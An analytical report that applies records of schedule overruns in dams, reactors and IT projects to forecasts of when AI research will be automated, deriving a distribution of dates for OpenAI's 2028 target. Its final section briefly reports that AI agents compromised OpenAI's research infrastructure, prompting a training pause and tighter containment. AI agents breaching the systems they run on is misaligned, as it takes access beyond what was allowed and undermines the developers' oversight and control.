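# Schedule overruns in large projects as a prior for automated AI research timelines

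## What an overrun is, and what AI research timelines predict

Large projects such as dams, railways, power stations and computer systems tend to finish later than their planners estimated, and researchers have recorded the delays of thousands of them. In recent years, AI companies and independent forecasters have predicted when AI research will be automated, with AI systems doing the work of the people who now build them. Some forecasters argue that readers should push these dates back to account for the record of delays in large projects. Others reply that training AI models is too different from building dams for that record to apply.

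A schedule overrun is the time a project takes beyond its planners' estimate. To compare projects of different lengths, analysts divide the actual duration by the estimated one, which gives the overrun ratio. A ratio of 1.0 means the project finished on schedule. If engineers plan to build a bridge in four years and take six, the overrun is two years and the ratio is 1.5. A one-year software project that also finishes two years late has a ratio of 3.0.

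The same division works for money, but a project's cost and schedule ratios can be very different. The builders of the Channel Tunnel predicted that trains would run from June 1993, at a cost of £4.9 billion. *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports that the opening had moved to May 1994 and the expected cost had risen to at least £10 billion. The eleven-month delay was modest for a project of many years, but the expected cost had more than doubled. Correcting a predicted date therefore requires schedule records, which are much harder to find than cost records.

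The ratio also depends on which estimate is used. If the bridge's promoters first estimated three years, then raised this to four when a minister approved the money, six years of building gives a ratio of 2.0 or 1.5. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* examines work that deals with this by comparing final results with the estimates made at set stages of business case approval. AI companies have no equivalent stages and announce their dates in livestreams and blog posts.

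### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department that became a journal paper in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. They attributed some of this to wishful thinking, but noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. In Buehler and colleagues' definition, a person confidently expects their own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late.

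Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of information people use. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, such as the building, contractor and site, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Planners focus on singular information and reason forward from the parts of the plan, which predictably leads them to underestimate the time needed. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 65%. People are bad at judging such combined probabilities intuitively. Adding some slack to the plan rarely fixes the problem, because planners anchor on their first estimate and adjust it too little.

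Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last, without trying to foresee how this one might fail. They called reasoning from the plan the "internal" approach and reasoning from similar cases the "external" approach, now usually known as the inside view and the outside view. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed the inside view for overoptimistic forecasts and added that decision makers tend strongly to see each problem as unique.

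The standard illustration comes from a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg retells in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of comparable teams at the same stage. He recalled that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, an overrun ratio of 3.2 against the longest guess and 5.3 against the shortest. The expert had what he needed to make both forecasts, but he used only the inside one until someone asked about other teams. The teams that gave up have no overrun ratio, so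 a record of finished projects leaves them out.

Kahneman and Tversky did not think the outside view was always available, because some problems are essentially unique. One of their examples was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia, and automated AI research looks similar. They suggested that predicting a different quantity could help. Development projects in different technologies may be easy to compare by the percentage by which they exceed their budgets, even when their costs are impossible to compare. That percentage reflects how realistic the planning was, and the causes of unrealistic planning recur across many fields. The case for applying construction records to AI uses the same reasoning. It requires only that people who set dates for AI research make the same sort of mistake as people who set dates for construction projects. However, Kahneman and Tversky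 were writing about cost, and they warned that no one had yet systematically evaluated their procedures.

Low estimates can also be deliberate. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, a reply to Lovallo and Kahneman, objected that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. His later account treats the two explanations as complementary, with self-deception explaining more where political and organisational pressure is low, and deliberate understatement explaining more where promoters compete for approval and money. This distinction matters for AI because companies that announce dates are also raising capital and recruiting staff, whereas independent forecasters have different reasons to favour early or late dates.

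### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure, which Flyvbjerg describes in three steps. The forecaster first identifies a reference class, a set of past projects broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. The forecaster then builds a probability distribution of outcomes from reliable data on those projects, and finally places the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

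Kahneman and Tversky's own version had five steps, and the additional ones concern how far to trust the evidence about the specific case. The expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates have predicted past results, and moves the estimate toward the class average, further if they have predicted poorly. The class average is the best forecast if intuition has no predictive power, and it adds nothing if intuition predicts perfectly. Most cases fall between these extremes, so the outside view seldom replaces the inside view completely.

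British transport planners were the first to adopt the method officially. In 2003 the Treasury found that the people who appraise public projects were systematically too optimistic, and told them to adjust their estimates of cost, benefits and duration using data from past projects. The Department for Transport then commissioned *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg with the consultancy Cowi, 2004), which supplied "uplifts", percentages to add to an estimate. The size of an uplift depends on how much risk of overrun the funder will accept. From August 2004, local authorities seeking money for transport schemes had to allow for optimism in this way.

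The first recorded use came that October, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts instead. A 50% chance of staying within budget required 40% more than the base cost, or £357 million, and an 80% chance required 57% more, or £400 million. The reviewers thought the promoters had prepared their estimate rigorously, and applying the uplifts did not require finding a fault in its arithmetic.

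These first uplifts covered only capital cost, although the Treasury had asked for corrections to duration as well. Later research for the Department for Transport also covered time overruns. The department's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) treats underestimated delivery times as part of the same bias. It combines the inside view, in which engineers list and price the risks they can identify, with the outside view, in which a statistical uplift covers what they cannot foresee. As a project advances and planners understand it better, the itemised risks may carry more weight, but some uplift always remains.

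Under the British scheme, Flyvbjerg explains, managers may use a lower uplift only if they have evidence, not just a feeling that their project is different, that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the reference class. Defenders of the AI comparison can cite this rule. Critics can respond that, as Flyvbjerg concedes, a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and an outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

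### Three milestones for automated AI research

OpenAI set two of the milestones in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (reported in Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The nearer one is an automated research intern, due by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI declared in the same post that it had reached the goal, by its own measurements. People still choose the task and decide what to do with the result.

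The automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, is harder to pin down. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered it when someone asked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a term he called "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The new goal was supposed to be more definite. Yet its description has varied:

- In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented it as a fully autonomous system able to run independent research projects, as The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* has it.
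- Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote in June that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers.
- In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment.

A system that did a third of OpenAI's research alongside its staff would arguably satisfy the June wording but clearly fail the October 2025 wording. Calculating an overrun ratio requires a fixed definition of completion. Everyone can see whether traffic is crossing a bridge, but here the same events could count as on time or years late, depending on which wording is used.

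The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the companies, predicts when the other milestone will arrive, which it calls the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so outsiders may never see a company pass this test. The test requires far more ability than an intern that handles tasks of a few days, but only within software.

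OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to pursue, designing it, building the code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. The Automated Coder milestone mainly concerns the third phase, building. A company could reach it while people still chose the experiments and judged the results, and a company whose AI did a good share of the work in all six phases might still want its human engineers. So it is not clear whether the Automated Coder or the automated AI researcher is easier to reach, and a forecast for one cannot be used as a forecast for the other. The AI Futures Project has a separate, higher milestone for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

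### Targets, medians and scenario years

The dates attached to these milestones also differ in kind. March 2028 is a company's target, the date by which the people doing the work aim to finish. People who set targets rarely say how likely they are to meet them. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that Altman called both of OpenAI's dates "plausible", which could mean a 30% chance of holding or an 80% chance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same difficulty about Anthropic. Some of that company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above one half, but its wording is inconsistent.

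An outside forecaster's median is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder, and his colleague Eli Lifland had a median of mid-2030. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gave even odds to the Automated Coder arriving after his median, so a later arrival would not by itself show that he made a mistake. Moving a forecaster's median later to account for overruns requires claiming that the forecaster's whole distribution is too early.

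The forecasts in the AI Futures Project's later update now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. A dam's duration includes its lawsuits and funding gaps, so applying dam records to the forecasts' medians would add back a kind of delay that they deliberately exclude. Lifland also already sets his forecast later than the output of the group's model to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations, so extending it again for unforeseen trouble would count some of that trouble twice.

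The year in a scenario can differ from its authors' median forecasts. The group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a detailed story in which AI companies automate coding and then reach superhuman AI, all in 2027. Many readers took the title for the authors' central forecast. In AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later, but redating the story would have taken a lot of work. All the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the single most likely year (the mode).

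The most likely year in a forecast, its mode, can fall well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030. Comparing an old mode with a new median can therefore show a delay when the forecast hasn't changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror for making this comparison when the group published a new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved later since he began the scenario, but part of the apparent slip came from comparing a mode with a median.

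Of these dates, OpenAI's target is most like a builder's completion date. The company announced the March 2028 target about 29 months ahead. If its project had the imaginary bridge's ratio of 1.5, the 29 months would become 43.5, and the automated AI researcher would arrive around June 2029. The dispute is over whether the delays of dams, railways and computer systems justify this calculation, and whether they justify any correction to the median of a forecaster who isn't running a project or defending a budget.

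## What the records show about late projects

The best-known overruns are in cost. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg lists the Sydney Opera House at 1,400% over budget in real terms, the IT system of Britain's National Health Service at 400–700%, Boston's Big Dig at 220% and Denver's airport at 200%. The opera house cost 15 times its budget but took 3.5 times as long to build as planned, about fourteen years instead of four. Using cost overruns to forecast completion dates will exaggerate the likely delay several times over.

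Even the most detailed study of IT projects has cost ratios for 4,677 projects and schedule ratios for only 962.

### A typical project on budget and a long tail

That study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from firms that agreed to share their records, and the rest from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. For each project, the researchers divided the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case, the document the organisation relied on when it decided to go ahead. The estimates usually described the most likely outcome and included little contingency, 15% at most.

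The median cost ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but a small number of very large overruns raised the mean to 1.8. An *Author's clarification* (2023) reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (11%) cost more than twice the estimate. The largest overrun was on a small workflow customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, a ratio of about 280, which alone adds 0.06 to the mean of the whole sample. The mean was 1.4 for private projects and 2.1 for public ones, but the shape of the tail did not differ significantly between the federal records and the firms' own.

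Flyvbjerg and colleagues then asked what curve describes the projects that went badly over. They found that a power law fits best. In a power law, the share of projects beyond a given ratio falls by the same factor each time the ratio doubles, however far out one starts. Under a normal curve the share collapses much faster. They write the density of the tail as

f(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) · (x / x₀)^(−α), for x > x₀

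where x is the overrun ratio, x₀ is the point at which the tail begins and α is the exponent. A lower α means a fatter tail. The share of tail projects that exceed some ratio x is then (x / x₀)^(−(α − 1)).

The estimated α is 2.3 for cost ratios above 2.0. Among projects that cost more than double their estimate, the formula puts 41% above four times the estimate, and 41% of those above eight times. The estimated α is 3.3 for schedule ratios above 1.08, so only 20% of projects remain in the tail each time the ratio doubles. About 5% of the cost tail lies beyond ten times its starting ratio, compared with 0.5% of the schedule tail.

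The exponent also determines whether the curve has a finite mean and variance. The mean is the sum of every possible ratio multiplied by its probability. If α is 2 or less, the probabilities of extreme ratios shrink too slowly for that sum to be finite. The variance uses squared ratios, so it is finite only if α is above 3. Cost overruns have an α of 2.3, which gives them a finite mean but an infinite variance, while schedule overruns have an α of 3.3, so both are finite. A forecaster can therefore average past delays and expect the average to stay roughly stable as more projects are added, although estimates of the spread will converge slowly because α is only just above 3.

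The fitted curve is usable for projects that finished more than 8% late. Roughly 47% of these projects took more than 1.5 times their planned duration, 24% more than twice, 10% more than three times and 3% more than five times. Their median ratio of actual to planned duration is about 1.46, and the mean is about 1.9. The published table of fits doesn't include the number of projects, out of 962, that finished more than 8% late, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a new project will be late at all.

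The schedule fit also has weaker support than the cost fit. The researchers compared the power law for cost directly with a lognormal distribution, and the power law fit clearly better. For schedule, they report only that a goodness-of-fit test could not reject the power law, and a lognormal might have passed that test too. The cost exponent depends on where the tail is taken to start, and falls below 2 for starting points anywhere between ratios of about 7 and 19. The researchers attribute the fat tail to faults that spread between connected components, which they illustrate with a simulation.

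### Two conventions for the exponent

In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) compared cost risk across 23 types of project and found that only IT had an exponent of 1 or less. They describe its mean as infinite. Percival's newsletter summary of the study, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the IT exponent as 0.92.

Comparing 0.92 directly with the 3.3 for schedules overstates the gap, because the two numbers use different conventions. The 2022 study reports the exponent of the density, α in the formula above. The 2026 study uses the Pareto 1 form and reports the exponent of the survival function, which gives the share of projects beyond a given ratio. The survival exponent is always exactly one lower than the density exponent, so 3.3 becomes 2.3 on the survival scale. On that scale, the mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or below, and the variance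 is infinite when it is 2 or below.

*Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), an older working paper by two members of the group, also reports a survival exponent. The table shows all the IT estimates on both scales.

| Source and quantity | Density exponent | Survival exponent | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg, cost, 1,471 projects | 3.1 | 2.1 | finite | finite |
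| Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022), cost, 4,677 projects | 2.3 | 1.3 | finite | infinite |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2026), cost, 5,360 projects | 1.92 | 0.92 | infinite | infinite |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022), schedule, 962 projects | 3.3 | 2.3 | finite | finite |

The estimated tail of cost overruns has become fatter with each publication, even after the conversion. The samples and cut-offs also changed, so IT projects may not have gotten worse. But the trend suggests that the exponent is hard to estimate precisely from a few hundred extreme cases, and the schedule exponent has been estimated only once.

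"Infinite mean" describes a fitted curve. Every real sample has a finite average, which is 1.73 for the IT projects in the 2026 data. An infinite mean implies that this average would keep rising as larger overruns entered the record. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), an insurance mathematics paper that cites the IT cost data, cautions that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from such a model. An infinite mean is even less plausible for durations, because a project heading for fifty times its planned length will usually lose its funding before it finishes and drop out of the record of completed projects.

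People can also apply the claim to projects it doesn't fit. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) sorts the same 11,011 projects into two groups. One contains solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines, which builders assemble from repeated standard parts. The other contains the remaining 19 types and has a survival exponent of 0.97, which again implies an infinite mean. But IT projects make up more than half of that second group, and IT was the only single type with an exponent at or below 1, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about dams or reactors alone.

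Both of these 2026 papers are about cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected schedule data but present only cost ratios. Their mean ratios range from 1.01 for solar power to 3.33 for nuclear waste storage, with hydroelectric dams at 1.75 and nuclear power at 2.20. Neither paper updates the 2022 schedule fit, whose newest projects finished in 2014.

### How late projects finish

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found that one in six was a "black swan", with an average cost overrun of 200% and a widely quoted schedule overrun of almost 70%. The study selected these projects by cost, so the 70% is the average delay among the projects that went furthest over budget. It therefore doesn't imply that a project has a one-in-six chance of a 70% delay. The projects with the worst delays could be different ones, and their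 delays would be longer.

The working paper on the same projects allows a better comparison. Budzier and Flyvbjerg give mean overruns for three overlapping groups:

| Group | Mean cost overrun | Mean schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 27% | 55% |
| Projects over budget | 70% | 60% |
| Black swans | 197% | 68% |

Across all the projects, the average delay was twice the average cost overrun, but delays were hardly longer on projects with larger cost overruns. Black swans, the projects with extreme cost overruns, exceeded their budgets by seven times as much as the average project and finished only slightly later. Cost overruns and delays evidently arise in different ways. A team that hires more people can spend three times its budget with a fairly ordinary delay, and a team that waits a year for a supplier may spend little in that time. These figures therefore don't support inferring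 an extreme schedule tail from an extreme cost tail.

The same pattern appears in the public sector. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public IT projects that lasted 35 months on average. The typical project met its budget and took 24% longer than planned, but that figure applies only to projects that stayed near their budgets, about 31% of cases by the paper's estimate. Black swan projects had a median cost overrun of 130% but a median delay of 41%. The paper also describes a large class of "starved" projects, whose budgets lost around three quarters of their value, but gives no schedule figure for them.

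One study arrives at 24% and the other at 55%, although both draw mainly on American government projects. Much of the difference is probably because the 24% is a median and the 55% is a mean. A few very late projects raise a mean without moving the median.

Older, mostly smaller studies of software projects tend to find shorter delays. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list several in their 2022 review. The mean schedule overrun was 23% in a survey of 89 in-house development projects, and 22% in both a survey of 32 systems and an interview study of 72 projects. The worst of those 72 overran by 525%. The consultancy Standish Group has published much higher averages, from 63% to 222%, but those averages include only projects that ran late, and academic critics have objected that its samples lean toward failures.

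The longest average delay in a reputable software dataset comes from a single company. Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, analysed 106 development projects at Landmark Graphics, a software firm. On average, they took twice as long as first estimated, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. The ratios of actual to estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution. For a slightly larger set of 121 Landmark projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg tabulate a mean overrun of 105% and a median of 79%. A lognormal with that mean and median would put about one project in eight on time or early, and about one in six beyond three times its estimate. Most projects at Landmark ran late, whereas in the public IT data delay was moderate for most projects and severe for a few.

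Little also found that the range of uncertainty at Landmark stayed nearly the same throughout a project, which matters for forecasts that people keep revising. Project managers speak of a "cone of uncertainty", meaning that estimates become more accurate as work proceeds. The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) adds that part of this improvement is arithmetic and would occur even if managers learned nothing. A new estimate of total duration cannot be shorter than the time already spent, so halfway through a project the actual duration can be at most twice any new estimate, and at the 80% point at most 1.25 times.

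Outside IT, the evidence on delay is patchier. Love, Sing, Wang and colleagues (2013) studied 276 Australian construction and engineering projects in *Probability distribution fitting of schedule overruns in construction projects*. Across the whole set, a four-parameter Burr distribution, a flexible skewed curve, described the delays best, and a normal curve did not fit. The best curve changed with contract size. For contracts above A$50 million it was a beta distribution, which has a fixed upper limit and so no long tail. Each size band contains few projects, so the choice of any one curve is tentative. Still, the largest projects in this sample showed no sign of the unbounded delays that a power law allows.

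Dams and reactors have worse records. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2014) covers 245 large dams, of which eight in ten finished late. The mean delay was 44% and the median 27%. The mean cost overrun was 96% and the median 27%. Here too, extreme cases raised the mean cost overrun well above the median. *An International Comparative Assessment of Construction Cost Overruns for Electricity Infrastructure* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 180 nuclear reactors, which on average took 64% longer and cost 117% more than projected.

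| Source | Sample | Planned baseline | Schedule result, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022) | 962 IT projects | Final business case | Power-law tail above 1.08, density exponent 3.3 |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,471 IT projects, mostly US public | Decision to go ahead | Mean 1.55; 1.68 for the worst sixth by cost |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,355 public IT projects | Initial expectation | Median 1.24 near budget; 1.41 for extreme cost cases |
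| Little | 106 software projects, one company | Original estimate | Mean 2.0, lognormal |
| Love and colleagues | 276 Australian construction projects | Probably contract award | Burr distribution overall; beta for the largest contracts |
| Ansar and colleagues | 245 large dams | Decision to build | Mean 1.44, median 1.27 |
| Sovacool and colleagues | 180 nuclear reactors | Projected construction time | Mean 1.64 |

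Most of the averages fall between about 1.2 and 2.0. That is a wide range for correcting a date, but it is far below the figures for the most famous overruns.

### Who is missing from the records

These datasets consist of projects that somebody chose to document and share. For the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms and 29 took part. For the earlier set of 1,471 projects, about 20 of 200 firms did. The researchers argue that firms which track their projects carefully are probably better managed, so the true overruns are worse than the recorded ones. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the firms that declined. The federal data are better evidence against selection bias, because firms did not have to volunteer for them and the cost overruns did not differ significantly from those of the participating firms.

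Other choices bias the sample in the opposite direction. The set of 1,471 projects includes 149 from reports by American and British government auditors, who have more reason to investigate troubled projects than those running smoothly.

Cancelled projects are the largest gap in the records. The 2022 study omits them because organisations seldom record final figures for abandoned work, and the Landmark data omit them too. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a British project to pay welfare benefits by card through post offices. Officials signed the contract in May 1996 and expected the system by January 1999. They abandoned it in May 1999, when the latest forecast had it finishing three years late. If it had met that forecast, its ratio would have been about 2.1. The software analyst Capers Jones, whose figures the working paper cites, reported cancellation rates between 13% and 29% in different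 years. If a fifth of projects never finish, a distribution built from the others covers only the delays of completed projects and omits the chance of cancellation.

Of the 1,471 projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg counted the federal ones as finished once they had spent at least 90% of their budgets. This rule is tolerable for studying cost but poor for studying duration, because a team can spend nearly all its money and still be months from a working system. The mean delay of 55% may therefore be too low.

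The IT datasets of 1,355, 1,471 and 5,392 projects are also not fully independent. They come from overlapping teams and each relies heavily on US federal records, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unrelated groups would be. Outsiders cannot see most of the underlying project records, so they cannot refit the curves or check how the team classified a particular case. The Shape of Code calls the Landmark set the only public data on how software projects revise their schedules. In their 2026 paper on modular projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that their cost results held up across different data sources, project sizes, durations and statistical methods. These checks are thorough, but the same people built the database. They ask other researchers to repeat their test with data of their own, and write that nobody should fully accept a theory based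 on one dataset.

### The dispute over baselines

The sharpest public criticism of this research concerns cost but applies equally to schedules. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that nine in ten of the 258 transport projects they studied had cost more than estimated. They concluded that deliberate understatement was the best explanation. Peter Love, who also led the Australian construction study, and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018) that a gap between an estimate and a final cost is no evidence that anyone lied. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, when the estimate describes an early idea of the project. The client may later add stations, change the route or meet new safety rules, and the comparison then counts those changes as estimating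 errors. Overruns measured from the award of the construction contract, when the design is much firmer, are a good deal smaller.

Love's own group has used that later starting point. Love and Sing (2013), in *Determining the probability distribution of rework costs in construction and engineering projects*, counted from contract award in a sample of 276 projects, probably the same one as in the study of delays.

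Flyvbjerg and several colleagues answered Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun* (2018), accusing them of mixing inconsistent baselines and relying on data with the outliers removed. They accepted that projects grow in scope but denied that this growth is the root cause of overruns. They argued that planners know from experience that clients add things, so an estimate that doesn't allow for additions is optimistic. In the 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues again argue for the early baseline. They measure from the final investment decision to learn whether the people who approved the project had good information. Contractors often bid low to win work, which distorts any measurement that starts from the tender.

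Much of the disagreement depends on the question being asked. Contract award is a sensible baseline for judging whether a builder kept its promises, and the investment decision for judging whether a government should have believed the original plan. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have the stronger position on motive, since one cannot tell a lie from a mistake by overrun ratios alone. But Flyvbjerg's baseline, the investment decision, is better suited to AI research timelines. OpenAI announced its March 2028 date well before anyone could have drawn up a detailed plan for an automated AI researcher, so delays counted from contract award would probably understate the uncertainty in that date.

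The objection about scope still applies to AI, but in the opposite direction. Dams and railways tend to gain requirements during construction, which lengthens the work. OpenAI's wording of its 2028 goal has become easier to satisfy, which would shorten any delay measured against it.

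## How to turn overrun ratios into a distribution over dates

Turning a target date into a probability distribution takes five steps. The forecaster chooses a starting date, measures the planned duration from there to the target, and multiplies it by a distribution of overrun ratios. The forecaster then removes completion dates that have already passed and reserves some probability for the project never finishing. The choice of starting date can shift the forecast by years.

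### From a target to a distribution

OpenAI announced its March 2028 target on 28 October 2025, which gives a planned duration of 29 months. This assumes the date is a plan. The Decoder describes a system that OpenAI aims to complete by then, but The Information describes a prediction of what the company will have. If OpenAI had already allowed for setbacks, multiplying the 29 months by an overrun ratio would count them twice.

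The example here uses a lognormal distribution of ratios with a median of 1.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of outcomes then fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median, between ratios of 0.91 and 2.47. The probability that the project finishes by a given date is

P = Φ((ln x − ln 1.5) / 0.5)

where x is the time from the announcement to that date, divided by 29 months, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

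These two parameters are informed by the data but not fitted to it. The median ratio was 1.27 for large dams and 1.79 for the software projects at Landmark Graphics, and 1.5 is about midway. The spread follows from the mean and median, because the log standard deviation of a lognormal distribution equals √(2 ln(mean/median)), which is 0.50 for the dams and 0.52 for Landmark. A lognormal with the dams' median and spread would make 68% of them late, but about 80% were, so the match is imperfect.

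| Percentile | Overrun ratio | Months from announcement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.79 | 23 | September 2027 |
| 25th | 1.07 | 31 | May 2028 |
| 50th | 1.50 | 43.5 | June 2029 |
| 75th | 2.10 | 61 | November 2030 |
| 90th | 2.85 | 83 | September 2032 |

The chance of finishing on time is about 21%. The mean date is December 2029, six months after the median, because a project can run late by far more than it can finish early. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, gives the example of a task estimated at one week that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. Its median duration is one week, but its mean is 1.17 weeks.

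Other defensible medians give quite different results. With the same spread and a median ratio of 1.2, the chance of being on time rises to 36% and the median date moves to September 2028. With a median ratio of 2.0, the chance is 8% and the median date is August 2030. The records are not enough to determine which median is right for an AI company.

Multiplying the planned duration by an overrun ratio, instead of adding a fixed number of months, assumes that delays grow in proportion to planned duration. *Activity delay patterns in project networks* (Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues, 2023) gives the best support for this assumption. It studied 180 construction schedules containing about 100,000 delayed activities. A regression of log delay on log planned duration gave a slope of 1.07, where exact proportionality would give 1. Planned duration alone did not explain the delays well. After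 the study also corrected for each activity's links to other activities and for the words in its name, a statistical test could no longer distinguish the remaining variation from a lognormal distribution.

Their result concerns the size of the delay when an individual activity, such as excavation or piping, is late. They model the chance of being late separately. The result therefore supports multiplication more directly than it supports a lognormal for the overrun ratio of a whole project.

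### Allowing for the time already passed

By early December 2026, a little over 13 of the 29 months had passed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and that the company described people as still central to AI development. The automated AI researcher had not arrived, so the distribution must exclude every outcome in which it arrived by then.

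If F(x) is the probability of finishing by ratio x, and e is the ratio already elapsed, the updated probability is

(F(x) − F(e)) / (1 − F(e))

Here e is 0.46. The original distribution gave the project less than a 1% chance of finishing in under 46% of the planned time, so learning that it hasn't finished by then changes the forecast little. The chance of being on time falls from 21% to 20%, and the median moves by about a week.

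Missing the target itself would shift the forecast more. If March 2028 passed without an automated AI researcher, the median would move from June 2029 to December 2029. If June 2029 also passed without one, the median would move to November 2030.

Cook warns in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* that this kind of calculation uses only elapsed time. Someone who knows that particular pieces of a project are complete should use that knowledge. For OpenAI, the obvious completed piece is the research intern, which the company says it delivered on schedule. A forecaster who thinks the intern was a large part of the work should expect less remaining time than these dates imply, but the overrun records can't be used to estimate how much less.

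### The chance of never finishing

Every distribution so far assumes that OpenAI eventually succeeds, because the overrun records contain only finished projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including cancelled projects would make their performance figures worse. But a cancelled project has no completion date, so the forecaster has to assign a separate probability to cancellation.

Capers Jones's cancellation rates for software range from 13% to 29%, which suggests reserving about 20% of the probability for the project never finishing. The remaining 80% follows the lognormal. After allowing for the time already passed, the chance of being on time is 16% and the median moves to February 2030. The distribution no longer has a 90th percentile, because the probability of ever finishing is 80%. Reserving 10% instead gives an 18% chance of being on time and a median of September 2029.

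An AI project could fail to finish because its builders decide that finishing is too dangerous, which seldom happens with a payroll system. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes for a slowdown. OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop development of systems it cannot adequately safeguard.

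The company has already acted on that pledge once, in July 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause was less than 2% of the planned duration, too little to affect the distribution. Narrower restrictions may cause even shorter delays. In August, OpenAI required its Astra models to run in more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to them fell by a further 59% in a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. These episodes provide little support for a large reserve, although a government order or a serious accident could cause a much longer delay.

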